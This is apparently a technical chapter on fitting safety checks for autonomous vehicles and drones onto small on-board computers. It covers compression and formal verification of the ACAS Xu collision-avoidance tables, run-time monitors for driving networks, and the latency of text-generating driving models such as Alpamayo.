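Decomposition splits the vehicle's model into parts that hardly affect each other. A simple drone model has six variables, a position and a speed along each of three axes. If the axes are independent, three two-variable tables can replace the single six-variable table, which reduces storage from 4 TB to 120 kB.

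Using a separate table for each axis loses no accuracy when a drone must stay inside a box-shaped area, because the drone is safe exactly when it is safe along every axis. Around an obstacle, the separate tables are too cautious. The drone hits the obstacle only if it overlaps with it along all three axes at once, but the tables do not record when each overlap happens. They may therefore rule out a safe flight path that leaves the obstacle's north–south range a second before it enters the east–west range.

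On a real drone, the axes also share the same rotors, so hard sideways acceleration leaves less thrust for climbing. Engineers therefore have to assume a reduced limit for each axis that the drone can always reach, which makes the filter even more cautious.

The other way is to train a neural network to estimate V. The memory it needs depends on its number of parameters, not on a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) trained such networks for problems with up to 80 dimensions and used one to keep a radio-controlled car from colliding on tracks that were not used in training. They worked backwards in time from the collision in short windows, using the result for each window as the starting point for training on the next.

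*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) uses a learned value in place of a control barrier function. The filter picks the nearest command that satisfies

V(next state) ≥ max( (1 − γΔt) × V(current state), 0 )

With the paper's γ of 3 per second and a step of 0.05 seconds, V may fall by at most 15% per step, for example from 2 to 1.7.

The safety guarantee is lost when the value is learned. If the network outputs +0.2 where the true value is −0.1, the filter lets the vehicle enter a state from which it cannot escape. An error in one training window can also carry over into all later windows. As with learned reachable sets, tests do not rule out such errors.

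### The collision table for unmanned aircraft

The best-studied example of stored safety decisions is ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried it in flight tests in 2014. ACAS Xa, the related system for airliners, is in service, and the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it was approved for European airspace in March 2025.

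Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table for horizontal turns in an early version. Seven variables define an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies and its heading
- the speeds of the two aircraft
- the time until they are no longer safely separated in altitude
- the system's previous advisory

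The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn required), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

ACAS Xu weighs possible futures by their probability, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assumes the worst one. For each state s and advisory a, the offline calculation finds a score

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

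R is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near-collision and slightly negative for an unnecessary alert. P is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum adds the average score of what happens next, provided the system keeps choosing the best advisory. Because the system works with averages, it leaves a small risk from intruders that do something very unlikely.

Once a second, ACAS Xu finds the grid point nearest to the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score. Since its sensors are imprecise, it actually looks up several possible states and weights their scores by probability. In this illustrative case, the intruder may be in either of two positions:

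| Advisory | Score in position 1 (60% likely) | Score in position 2 (40% likely) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −1 | −30 | −12.6 |
| Weak right | −5 | −8 | −6.2 |

The system turns right, although "clear of conflict" is better in the more likely position. With several intruders, it combines the scores for each in a similar way, so the table has to store scores and not just the best advisory.

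### Why it did not fit, and how 45 networks made it fit

The original calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. Julian and colleagues started with a version that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180. It has 120 million states with five scores each, which takes 2.4 GB at four bytes per score.

Certified aircraft computers could not store the table, although any modern phone could. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the system had to run on existing equipment. The team considered anything under 120 MB small enough for that equipment. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states.

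The team then trained a neural network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores. The network needed 2.4 MB of memory, a thousandth of the table's size, and disagreed with the table in 2% of states. Ordinary training had reproduced only 72–74% of the turn advisories, because the best two scores are often so close that a small error swaps them. The team raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily if they lowered the best score or raised one of the others.

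The network took up less storage than the table, but computing an advisory with it took 50 times as long, because a lookup reads a few stored numbers while the network needs about 600,000 multiplications. One run of the network took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer. With 30 intruders and ten possible states for each, the network would have to run 300 times. That would take 180 milliseconds on that computer, and more than the available second on a processor six times slower.

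Removing connections from the network did not solve this. Errors doubled once 60% of the connections were gone, and keeping track of the rest would have used up much of the time saved. The solution was to split the table by previous advisory (five options) and time until loss of vertical separation (nine options), and to train a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Together the small networks take about as much memory as the large one, but only one runs for any given state, so the running time fell to 97% of the original table's.

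In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 in 10,000 for the table. The difference is too small to call either safer. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters versus 2.7% for the table.

### Where networks and table disagree

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the published networks with the tables state by state. They agreed in 92–99% of the states where no turn is necessary, but in only 57–70% of those that require one. An overall average obscures the lower agreement because "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, is by far the most common advisory.

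Compression may not explain all of the disagreement. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with about 90 million states each, or 450 million in total, while the networks come from an early prototype with 120 million. Some advisories probably changed between the versions. The simulations also suggest that a different advisory can be just as safe. But for an aviation authority, the table is the approved specification, so developers have to justify every difference.

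### Proofs by splitting cases

Simulations cannot cover every input, so researchers tried to prove properties of the networks. Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs. If a ReLU's input is positive, the unit is active and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the active units are known, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard linear solver can check whether any input breaks the property.

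Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method with a tiny network that has two such units:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

To prove that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, a solver can go through the combinations:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | x, so at most 0 |
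| Both active or both inactive | | Only 0 | 0 |

With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of them never need checking. If the input lies between 1 and 2, for instance, the first unit must be active and the second inactive, so only one case remains. Reluplex also lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs do not settle the question. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image-processing networks, notes that many problems need no splits at all. (Networks that interpret camera images are far larger, which makes proofs about them a separate problem.)

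Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that certain networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Proving full agreement with the table takes much longer. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the states into boxes and checked each box for advisories that the network could give but the table would not. A fast tool that overestimates the possible outputs settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest, mostly in areas where the aircraft has to turn.

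That covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at a fixed speed and at the same altitude. Including all speeds gives 121 times as many boxes. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months, and would have to start again whenever someone retrained the network.

Proving the property for a smaller network first can save time. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) joins two networks into one whose output is the difference between theirs, and calculates an upper limit ε on that difference. If the small network always scores a turn more than 2ε above "clear of conflict", the large network must also score the turn higher.

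### A correct advisory can still lead to a collision

A proof about a single advisory does not cover a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movement. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight.

Their method rounds each state to a grid before the network sees it. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the program can run the network on every one, however many ReLUs the network has. The program starts from every possible collision and steps back one second at a time, keeping the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the next state. If a chain of these states reaches back to when the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the program has found a collision that the system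 fails to prevent.

It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. Random testing can easily miss such cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions, so most batches contained none.

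Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system avoids all collisions for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They analysed the networks, not the original table, so the collisions they found may come from the table's design as well as from the compression.

### Decision diagrams

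Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without changing any advisory. They used binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and store identical parts only once. For example, a full tree for the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)" has seven nodes. A diagram that starts with y needs only three, because the answer is "no" whenever y is false. The order of the questions affects the size, since starting with x, followed by y and then z, takes four nodes.

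In the ACAS Xu diagrams, 30 bits describe the state. The researchers numbered the grid so that neighbouring points differ in only one bit, which creates more identical parts. They also used software to search for a good order of questions. For one table, reordering the questions cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The five finished diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or 11.9 MB together, while each original table takes 944 MB.

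Much of that saving comes from leaving out the scores. A plain list of the best advisory for each of 90 million states would take 34 MB at three bits per state, so the diagrams themselves reduce the size by a factor of 12 to 19. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that without scores, the system cannot combine results for several intruders. It also cannot weigh several possible positions of one intruder, as in the example above.

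The team timed 10 million random lookups on each computer. Times are in microseconds.

| Computer | Network, average | Network, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.5 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
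| FPGA | Not tested | Not tested | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The original table took an average of 123 microseconds on the desktop PC and did not fit on the small boards. The figures for the network are somewhat uncertain because its shortest run on the desktop took 9 nanoseconds, too little time for its 13,000 multiplications, so some runs may have ended early.

The longest lookup times probably came more from the operating system than from the diagrams. Finding an advisory takes at most about 130 questions, which would take 13 microseconds even if each one needed a slow memory access of 100 nanoseconds. On the FPGA, which runs the diagram directly in hardware, no lookup took longer than 2.2 microseconds. However, one diagram used more than 70% of the chip's fast memory, so all five would not fit.

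Diagrams also make properties easy to prove. Software intersects the diagram with the states that would violate a property, and if the intersection is empty, the property holds. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the Reluplex work this way, and four of them failed in at least one of the original tables. Katz and colleagues had proved them only for some of the networks. A property that holds for a compressed copy may therefore be false for the original, and someone then has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

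### A network with a list of its mistakes

Damour and colleagues introduced a safety net that keeps the network and adds a small table of the states the network gets wrong. The system checks the table first, uses the stored advisory if the current state is there, and otherwise runs the network.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two safety nets for simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. They ran the neural networks on every grid point and stored each wrong answer.

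| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average lookup on a workstation processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X tables require, but their systems are far simpler. The horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second and has only 2.15 million states. A plain list with one byte per state would take 2.2 MB, less than half the size of the safety net. For the vertical system, such a list would take 36 MB, about a sixth of the size of its safety net. The corrections are so large because each one takes 210 to 280 bytes, mostly to record which state it belongs to. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20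 MB.

A safety net could be worthwhile for the full system, which has an estimated 1.2 billion states in each part of the table, but nobody knows how many of those states a network would get wrong.

They give very different figures for Damour and colleagues' earlier safety nets, with networks of 122 and 218 MB and corrections of only 162 and 39 kB. The corrections are small partly because they cover fixed speeds and a single altitude. If other speeds needed as many corrections, the 162 kB would grow to about 20 MB. The network sizes are doubtful, because a network with six layers of 50 units takes about 53 kB, and 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the earlier study, gives 3 MB for the set of 45 networks.

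### File size and approval

Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net is easier to certify than a network alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence of how a network behaves on inputs outside its tests. A safety net is tested at every grid point and its list of corrections covers the network's errors there, so even a poor network is acceptable, though it makes the list longer. The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points, where the system rounds to the nearest one. Damour and colleagues' proofs also cover that space, but they are slower.

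Decision diagrams also match the table at every grid point, but their program has about 1.5 million lines of automatically generated C code. No one can review that by hand, so Boniol and colleagues checked it by running it on every entry in the table. A plain table needs only a few lines of code and a check that the stored data matches the original.

A compressed file can also need a lot of working memory even if it takes up little storage. Julian and colleagues rejected image-compression methods such as JPEG 2000 because the aircraft would have to unpack the whole table into working memory.

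Engineers may have to shrink networks further to fit them on the smallest computers. Storing each parameter in one byte would shrink the 45 ACAS Xu networks to about 0.6 MB, which would fit in the Crazyflie's 1 MB of flash storage if its other software left enough room. But this quantisation changes the networks' outputs, so engineers would have to repeat the proofs or rebuild the list of corrections for the quantised version.

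## Can the driving neural network itself be checked on board?

A vehicle's on-board computer cannot prove that the driving network will respond safely to the next camera image, because such proofs take seconds or minutes even on powerful computers. Engineers can prove some properties of the network before installing it. During operation, the on-board computer can check for signs that the network is unreliable on a particular image, and it can check the trajectory that the network produces.

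### How large a camera network can a prover handle?

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs with a clear meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A camera network has thousands of inputs, at least one per pixel, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Provers therefore usually start from one image x and cover small changes to it:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then F(x′) is in A

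Here F is the network, x′ is the changed image, ε is the largest change per pixel and A is the set of acceptable outputs, for example all steering angles to the right.

Researchers compare their provers in an annual competition. The table lists some of the networks described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

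| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Metaroom, image classification | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| Vision transformers, image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, because some of the tasks for VGG-16, the largest network, change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are more relevant to driving, because the newest driving models are also transformers. The researchers who supplied these transformers shrank them to two or three layers to make proofs feasible, and the shrunken networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A prover may still spend up to 100 seconds on each task.

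*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) reports that the best prover in the 2024 competition settled 98 of 100 tasks for the Metaroom networks, proving the property in 91 and finding a counterexample in seven. The provers ran on rented servers. The 2025 rules allow up to six hours for each set of tasks, or 3.6 minutes per task for a set of 100.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) studied two networks that steer a simulated car from grey images of 80 by 64 pixels. One was ResNet18, a standard design with about 11 million parameters. The goal was to prove that each network steers right in right-hand bends and left in left-hand bends, even if the brightness changes. An established prover working directly on the pixels took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds per property on a desktop graphics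 card.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and redraws it, then reduced each image to eight numbers. The prover covered ranges of those numbers instead of ranges of 5,120 pixels. Most proofs took 0.3 to 0.9 seconds, and the slowest took 1.8 seconds. The prover could not confirm that ResNet18 always steers right in right-hand bends when the brightness could vary between 50% and 150% of normal.

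The faster proofs cover only images the autoencoder can produce. They depend on the steering network responding to a reconstructed image almost exactly as it does to the original, and Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%. The ranges also come from images close to the average for each kind of bend. The proofs do not cover a scene with a fallen tree if no training image shows one.

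### Why no prover runs within a control cycle

Even the fastest of these proofs would take three control cycles of 100 milliseconds each. The slowest ones are a bigger problem. A prover computes a shape, such as a zonotope, that contains every output the network could give. If the shape contains an unsafe output, that may be only because it also includes outputs the network can't give, so the prover splits the task into smaller ones, which takes more time.

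Koller and colleagues cut the average number of subtasks for ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652 by discarding inputs already proven safe, but one task still needed 36,134. In another comparison, their slowest proof took 40.1 seconds on a laptop's main processor and 6.9 seconds on its graphics chip, for networks with only 13,000 parameters. Since the number of subtasks can grow exponentially, the running time has no useful upper limit.

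A prover that never splits has a fixed running time. If it uses boxes, it computes a lowest and a highest value for every unit, which takes about twice the computation of an ordinary run. For a small network, there could be time to do this in every cycle. But after many layers, the boxes are usually too wide to prove anything. Zonotopes are tighter but start with one generator for every pixel that may change. If every pixel of a 5,120-pixel image may change, they take over 5,000 times as many multiplications as an ordinary run.

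A faster prover would not solve the whole problem either. A proof about the current image shows only that small changes to the image would not alter the network's answer, not that the answer is right. If a network mistakes the white side of a lorry for bright sky, it may make the same mistake on every similar image, and the proof would then succeed even though the answer is wrong.

### Why the deployed network differs from the verified one

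Engineers usually verify a network at its original numerical precision. They then quantise it to make it fast enough for the vehicle, and a compiler rearranges its calculations to suit the chip, either of which can change the network's outputs.

Suppose a tiny network brakes whenever

0.34a − 0.26b > 0

where the inputs a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1. The lowest possible result is 0.34 × 0.9 − 0.26 × 1 = 0.046, so the network always brakes. Storing each weight in four bits allows only 16 values, for example from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. Both weights then round to 0.3, and the lowest result becomes 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.03. The quantised network sometimes fails to brake, although the proof for the original was correct.

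Compilation can change a network's results because it can reorder additions, and the computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 1. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. The differences in a real network are normally tiny, but they can change a decision when two options score almost equally.

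Some provers in the competition also reported outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those of the standard software for running the networks. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them all.

Large driving models depend on both steps. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sped up Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model with 10 billion parameters. Storing the weights of the model's main part in four bits and using eight bits for intermediate values reduced memory use from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes and running time from 176 to 151 milliseconds. The part that calculates the trajectory kept 16-bit numbers because it is the most sensitive to rounding.

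With all the changes combined, the average position error of the best of six predicted trajectories rose by about 8 centimetres, while the error of a single prediction fell. These averages do not show whether the model now makes a different decision in a given scene.

Provers can deal with rounding in several ways:

- **Prove a larger margin.** In the example, rounding shifts each weight by at most 0.05, so the output shifts by at most 0.1. If the original network's lowest result had been above 0.1, the proof would have covered the quantised one too. Xiang and Shao's method of bounding the difference between two networks serves the same purpose.
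- **Include the rounding in the bounds.** PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, calculates bounds that remain valid despite floating-point rounding. Wider bounds make more proofs inconclusive.
- **Model the exact arithmetic.** This gives the most precise answer but creates more cases. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, while a unit with an eight-bit output can have up to 256 steps.

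The traffic-sign networks in the competition are an extreme case of quantisation, because many of their units output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their input.

An exact proof applies to only one compiled version. Li and colleagues' compiler tries several implementations of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so a new chip or compiler version may change the arithmetic and invalidate the proof. A proof with a margin large enough to cover all these versions is less precise but remains valid across them.

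### Confidence scores and distances

A run-time monitor for a network calculates a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The cheapest score uses numbers that the network has already produced. A network that recognises objects gives each class a number zᵢ and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

If the network gives "car", "cyclist" and "empty road" scores of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax function converts them to shares of 94%, 5% and 2%. A monitor might raise an alarm when the highest share falls below 80%. This takes about a microsecond and a few bytes of memory.

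However, an unfamiliar image can also produce a high share. If an image with stronger contrast doubled all three numbers, the share for "car" would rise from 94% to 99.7%, although the object would be no easier to recognise. A steering network that outputs only an angle doesn't produce these shares. Engineers can train it to estimate its own error as a second output, but that estimate may also be wrong on unfamiliar images.

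A second method looks inside the network. One of the last layers might describe an image with 128 numbers, called features. Before deployment, engineers record these features for many training images and store their average μ and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary together. On the road, the monitor calculates how far the current features f are from the average:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix matters because features often rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but D is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because features this correlated are rarely far from average in opposite directions.

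With 128 features, the stored matrix takes 66 kilobytes, about a third of the Crazyflie flight controller's memory. The calculation takes about 0.8 milliseconds on that controller, at four clock cycles per operation. Storing only the average and spread of each feature would take about 1 kilobyte, but would treat both points as equally normal. Neither version can detect anything that the earlier layers have discarded, and a network trained only to follow lane markings may discard all information about an animal on the road.

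### Separate detectors and multiple networks

A separate anomaly detector avoids this problem by examining the image itself. One option is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce typical images, so a large difference between an image and its reproduction suggests something new. In Parameshwaran and Wang's experiment, the eight-number descriptions of clear and motion-blurred images fell into largely separate groups, which suggests that a detector could distinguish them. They used the autoencoder only for proofs and did not test it as a detector.

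The detector needs its own computing time and memory, and it too may be wrong. It may miss a strange object because it redraws it well, or raise an alarm over a harmless shadow. But it can be small enough to verify. The competition includes networks with 342,000 to 855,000 parameters that detect changes in the type of input. In 2024, the best provers settled 71 of 72 tasks for these networks and found counterexamples in eight of them, so the detectors did not always behave as required.

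The method that needs the most computing resources compares several outputs. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks that all run on the same image. If five networks output steering angles of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 9 degrees, the average is 4 degrees and the standard deviation is 2.6, which might be enough to trigger an alarm. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times and randomly switches off some of its units on each run, which takes less memory than an ensemble but just as much time.

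The table gives calculated overheads for a network that takes 30 milliseconds per image, about the speed of the large network Martín and colleagues ran on a Jetson Orin Nano. The distance calculation is assumed to run on one 1 GHz processor core.

| Method | Total time per image | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 30 ms | None |
| Confidence score | 30 ms | A few bytes |
| Distance with 512 features | 32 ms | 1 MB |
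| Separate detector a fifth as large | 36 ms | A fifth of the network's |
| Five runs with dropout | 150 ms | Almost none |
| Five separate networks | 150 ms | Four times the network's |

On a nano-drone, memory is the tighter limit. Five copies of the 304-kilobyte network that locates a person would take 1.52 megabytes, nearly all the main on-chip memory of a GAP9. Sharing the early layers saves memory and computation. If only the last tenth of the network runs five times, total computation rises by 40% instead of 400%, but a mistake in the shared layers may then affect all five answers.

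A graphics processor can also handle several runs at once. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, using Alpamayo 1.5's predecessor on a desktop AI computer. Generating one trajectory took about 4 seconds, and generating six took 13.3. After the researchers made all six share the early stages and removed some wasted steps, generating six took 4.1 seconds. They wanted several trajectories to choose from, but a monitor could also use the spread between them as a warning.

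### How many alarms are false?

A monitor's detection rate is the share of problem images that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that trigger one. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The rates also depend on the test images. Heavy snow, for example, is easier to detect than an unusual vehicle, so a rate measured on one set of images may not hold on another road.

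Suppose a monitor detects 95% of problem images and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. At ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 shows a problem, the monitor raises about 500 false alarms for each correct one.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to one every 13 minutes if the images were independent. But consecutive images are very similar, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two. Waiting for three alarms would also delay detection by 200 milliseconds.

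Conformal prediction is a cheap way to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate α. Engineers calculate the monitor's score for n ordinary images that the network has not trained on, sort the scores, and set the threshold at number

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. With 999 images and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. A new ordinary image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands above the threshold is at most 1%. This holds for any score, however poor, and whatever the distribution of the scores. On board, the method needs one stored number and one comparison.

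This limit applies only to false alarms. If the score cannot distinguish a fallen tree from an empty road, the monitor still has a false-alarm rate of 1% but misses nearly every tree. To limit missed detections in the same way, engineers need a collection of problem images, and the limit then applies only to problems like the ones in that collection.

Low false-alarm rates also require a lot of data. At ten images a second, a car takes 288,000 images in eight hours. Allowing one false alarm in that time means a rate of 1 in 288,000, which requires at least 287,999 calibration images. These images should be independent, so they can't all come from a single eight-hour drive.

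The calculation assumes that new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images. If engineers calibrate the monitor in daylight, many ordinary images at dusk may exceed the threshold. Fog, by contrast, removes detail, so an autoencoder may redraw a foggy image more accurately than a clear one. The monitor may then give no warning even though the image contains little information for the driving network.

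Separate thresholds for day, night and rain reduce the problem, provided the vehicle recognises which one applies. The vehicle can also adjust the threshold while driving, raising it after each false alarm and lowering it slightly otherwise, but it then has to find out which alarms were false. It can check a prediction of where another car will be in one second by measuring the car's position a second later, but it has no such feedback for an object it never noticed.

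Conformal prediction can also replace a proof when a network is too large for one, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. NNV, a prover in the 2025 competition, uses it for larger networks and inputs, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

### Models that generate text before acting

The newest driving models generate a short explanation before they calculate a trajectory, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. They produce it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each one requires another run through the language part of the model. The total running time is therefore

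T = T_fixed + n × t_token

where n is the number of tokens and T_fixed covers processing the images and calculating the trajectory. The model decides for itself when the explanation is finished, so n varies from scene to scene.

In Jeon and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1 generated 10.12 tokens per second.

| Number of tokens | Time for the text |
|---|---|
| 11, the fewest in practice | 1.1 s |
| 20, the most in practice | 2.0 s |
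| 256, the default limit | 25.3 s |

The researchers never observed more than 20 tokens, but the model is allowed to generate up to 256, so a worst-case analysis has to assume 25 seconds. A limit of 20 would reduce this to 2 seconds, but they kept the default of 256 because a tighter limit might impair the model's reasoning.

A limit can also cut a model off too early. *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) describes models that use their whole allowance on introductory text and stop before they answer. Alpamayo still produces a trajectory if its reasoning is cut off, because a separate part of the model calculates it, but that trajectory is based on incomplete reasoning.

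Shorter explanations are more reliable in this respect. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces full sentences with a code of two to six tokens. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, each token takes 3.25 milliseconds. An 80-token explanation takes 279 to 307 milliseconds, depending on input length, while a six-token code takes 39 to 66. With the longest input, at most 11 tokens would fit into the system's 83-millisecond cycle. These figures exclude image preparation and final trajectory processing.

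Another approach is to send the action before generating the text. *TacitVLA* (2026) sends the action after 127 milliseconds in one robot task and generates the text while the robot is moving. A version that generates the text first takes 220 milliseconds. In a driving test, the action took 2.1 times as long to arrive when the text was generated first. Text generated after the action can still help with the next decision, but a monitor that reads it cannot stop the current action before it starts.

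Li and colleagues still generated the text first, but sped it up with a small draft model that proposes eight tokens at once. The large model checks them together and accepts 5.6 on average. This cut the time to generate the text from 272 to 58 milliseconds. The saving depends on how predictable the text is. A 16-token explanation needs about three rounds at the average rate, but up to 16 if only one token is accepted each time. Unusual scenes probably lead to less predictable text, so the method may save less time in them.

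### NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge

Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026, is small enough to run in a car. Its language part has about 2 billion parameters and generates an explanation only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera input to trajectory on the DRIVE AGX Thor.

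*英伟达博客发声*, from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives more detail. The model has about 2.65 billion parameters, some 35,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the proving competition. It processes 22 images from six cameras in each round. In routine driving, it outputs a special marker instead of an explanation, but it still processes the images and calculates a trajectory. NVIDIA has not disclosed any separate risk detector that makes this choice, so the model itself has to identify difficult scenes.

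Skipping the text lowers the average running time but not the running time in complicated traffic. If the model mistakes a difficult scene for a routine one, it responds quickly but without the reasoning. The running time is also not guaranteed to stay within 160 to 190 milliseconds. NVIDIA's optimised version uses a draft model like Li and colleagues', so its running time may depend on how predictable the explanation is.

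Engineers have to convert the model to eight-bit numbers and compile it for the Thor, so a proof about the original would not automatically apply to the compiled version. At one byte per parameter, the converted model takes about 2.7 gigabytes. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a far larger 23.7 gigabytes for Alpamayo 1. Even so, 2.7 gigabytes is about 140 times the on-chip memory of NXP's safety processor, so a second copy could not run there as a checker.

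### What can check the trajectory in the time left?

In the earlier example of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the car had 280 milliseconds, of which the camera, data bus and brakes took 115. If Alpamayo 2 Edge's running time starts once the images have arrived, the total is 275 to 305 milliseconds. This leaves at most 5 milliseconds for a check, and in the slowest case the car is 25 milliseconds late even without one. Slowing to about 49 km/h would make room for the slowest case and a 10-millisecond check.

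A simple check of the trajectory runs easily on board, because the trajectory has the same form whether or not the model has generated text: 64 positions, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Testing at each position whether an upright box around the car overlaps a box around any of 20 other objects takes about 5,000 comparisons, or 26 microseconds on an 800 MHz safety processor. The Munich supervisor's test of whether the car can physically follow a trajectory takes about 1.1 milliseconds, and distance rules such as RSS add little more.

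These collision and distance checks need a list of objects, which the model doesn't supply because it goes directly from images to a trajectory. The car must get the list from a second source, such as radar or a conventional perception system. That source can run in parallel with the model, so only the final comparison has to wait for the trajectory.

The explanation itself is a poor basis for a check because its wording seems to have little influence on the path. When Jeon and colleagues made six trajectories share one explanation, the error of the best trajectory was 0.74 metres, compared with 0.73 otherwise, and the trajectories remained about as varied.

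NVIDIA trained a separate model, AlpaJudge, to rate explanations, but the version that examines camera images also uses the car's later movements, so it can only run after them. 雷峰网 reports that in one training experiment with a different rating method, the automatic score rose by 13.4% but human ratings rose by only 1.8%. With AlpaJudge, the automatic score rose by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%.

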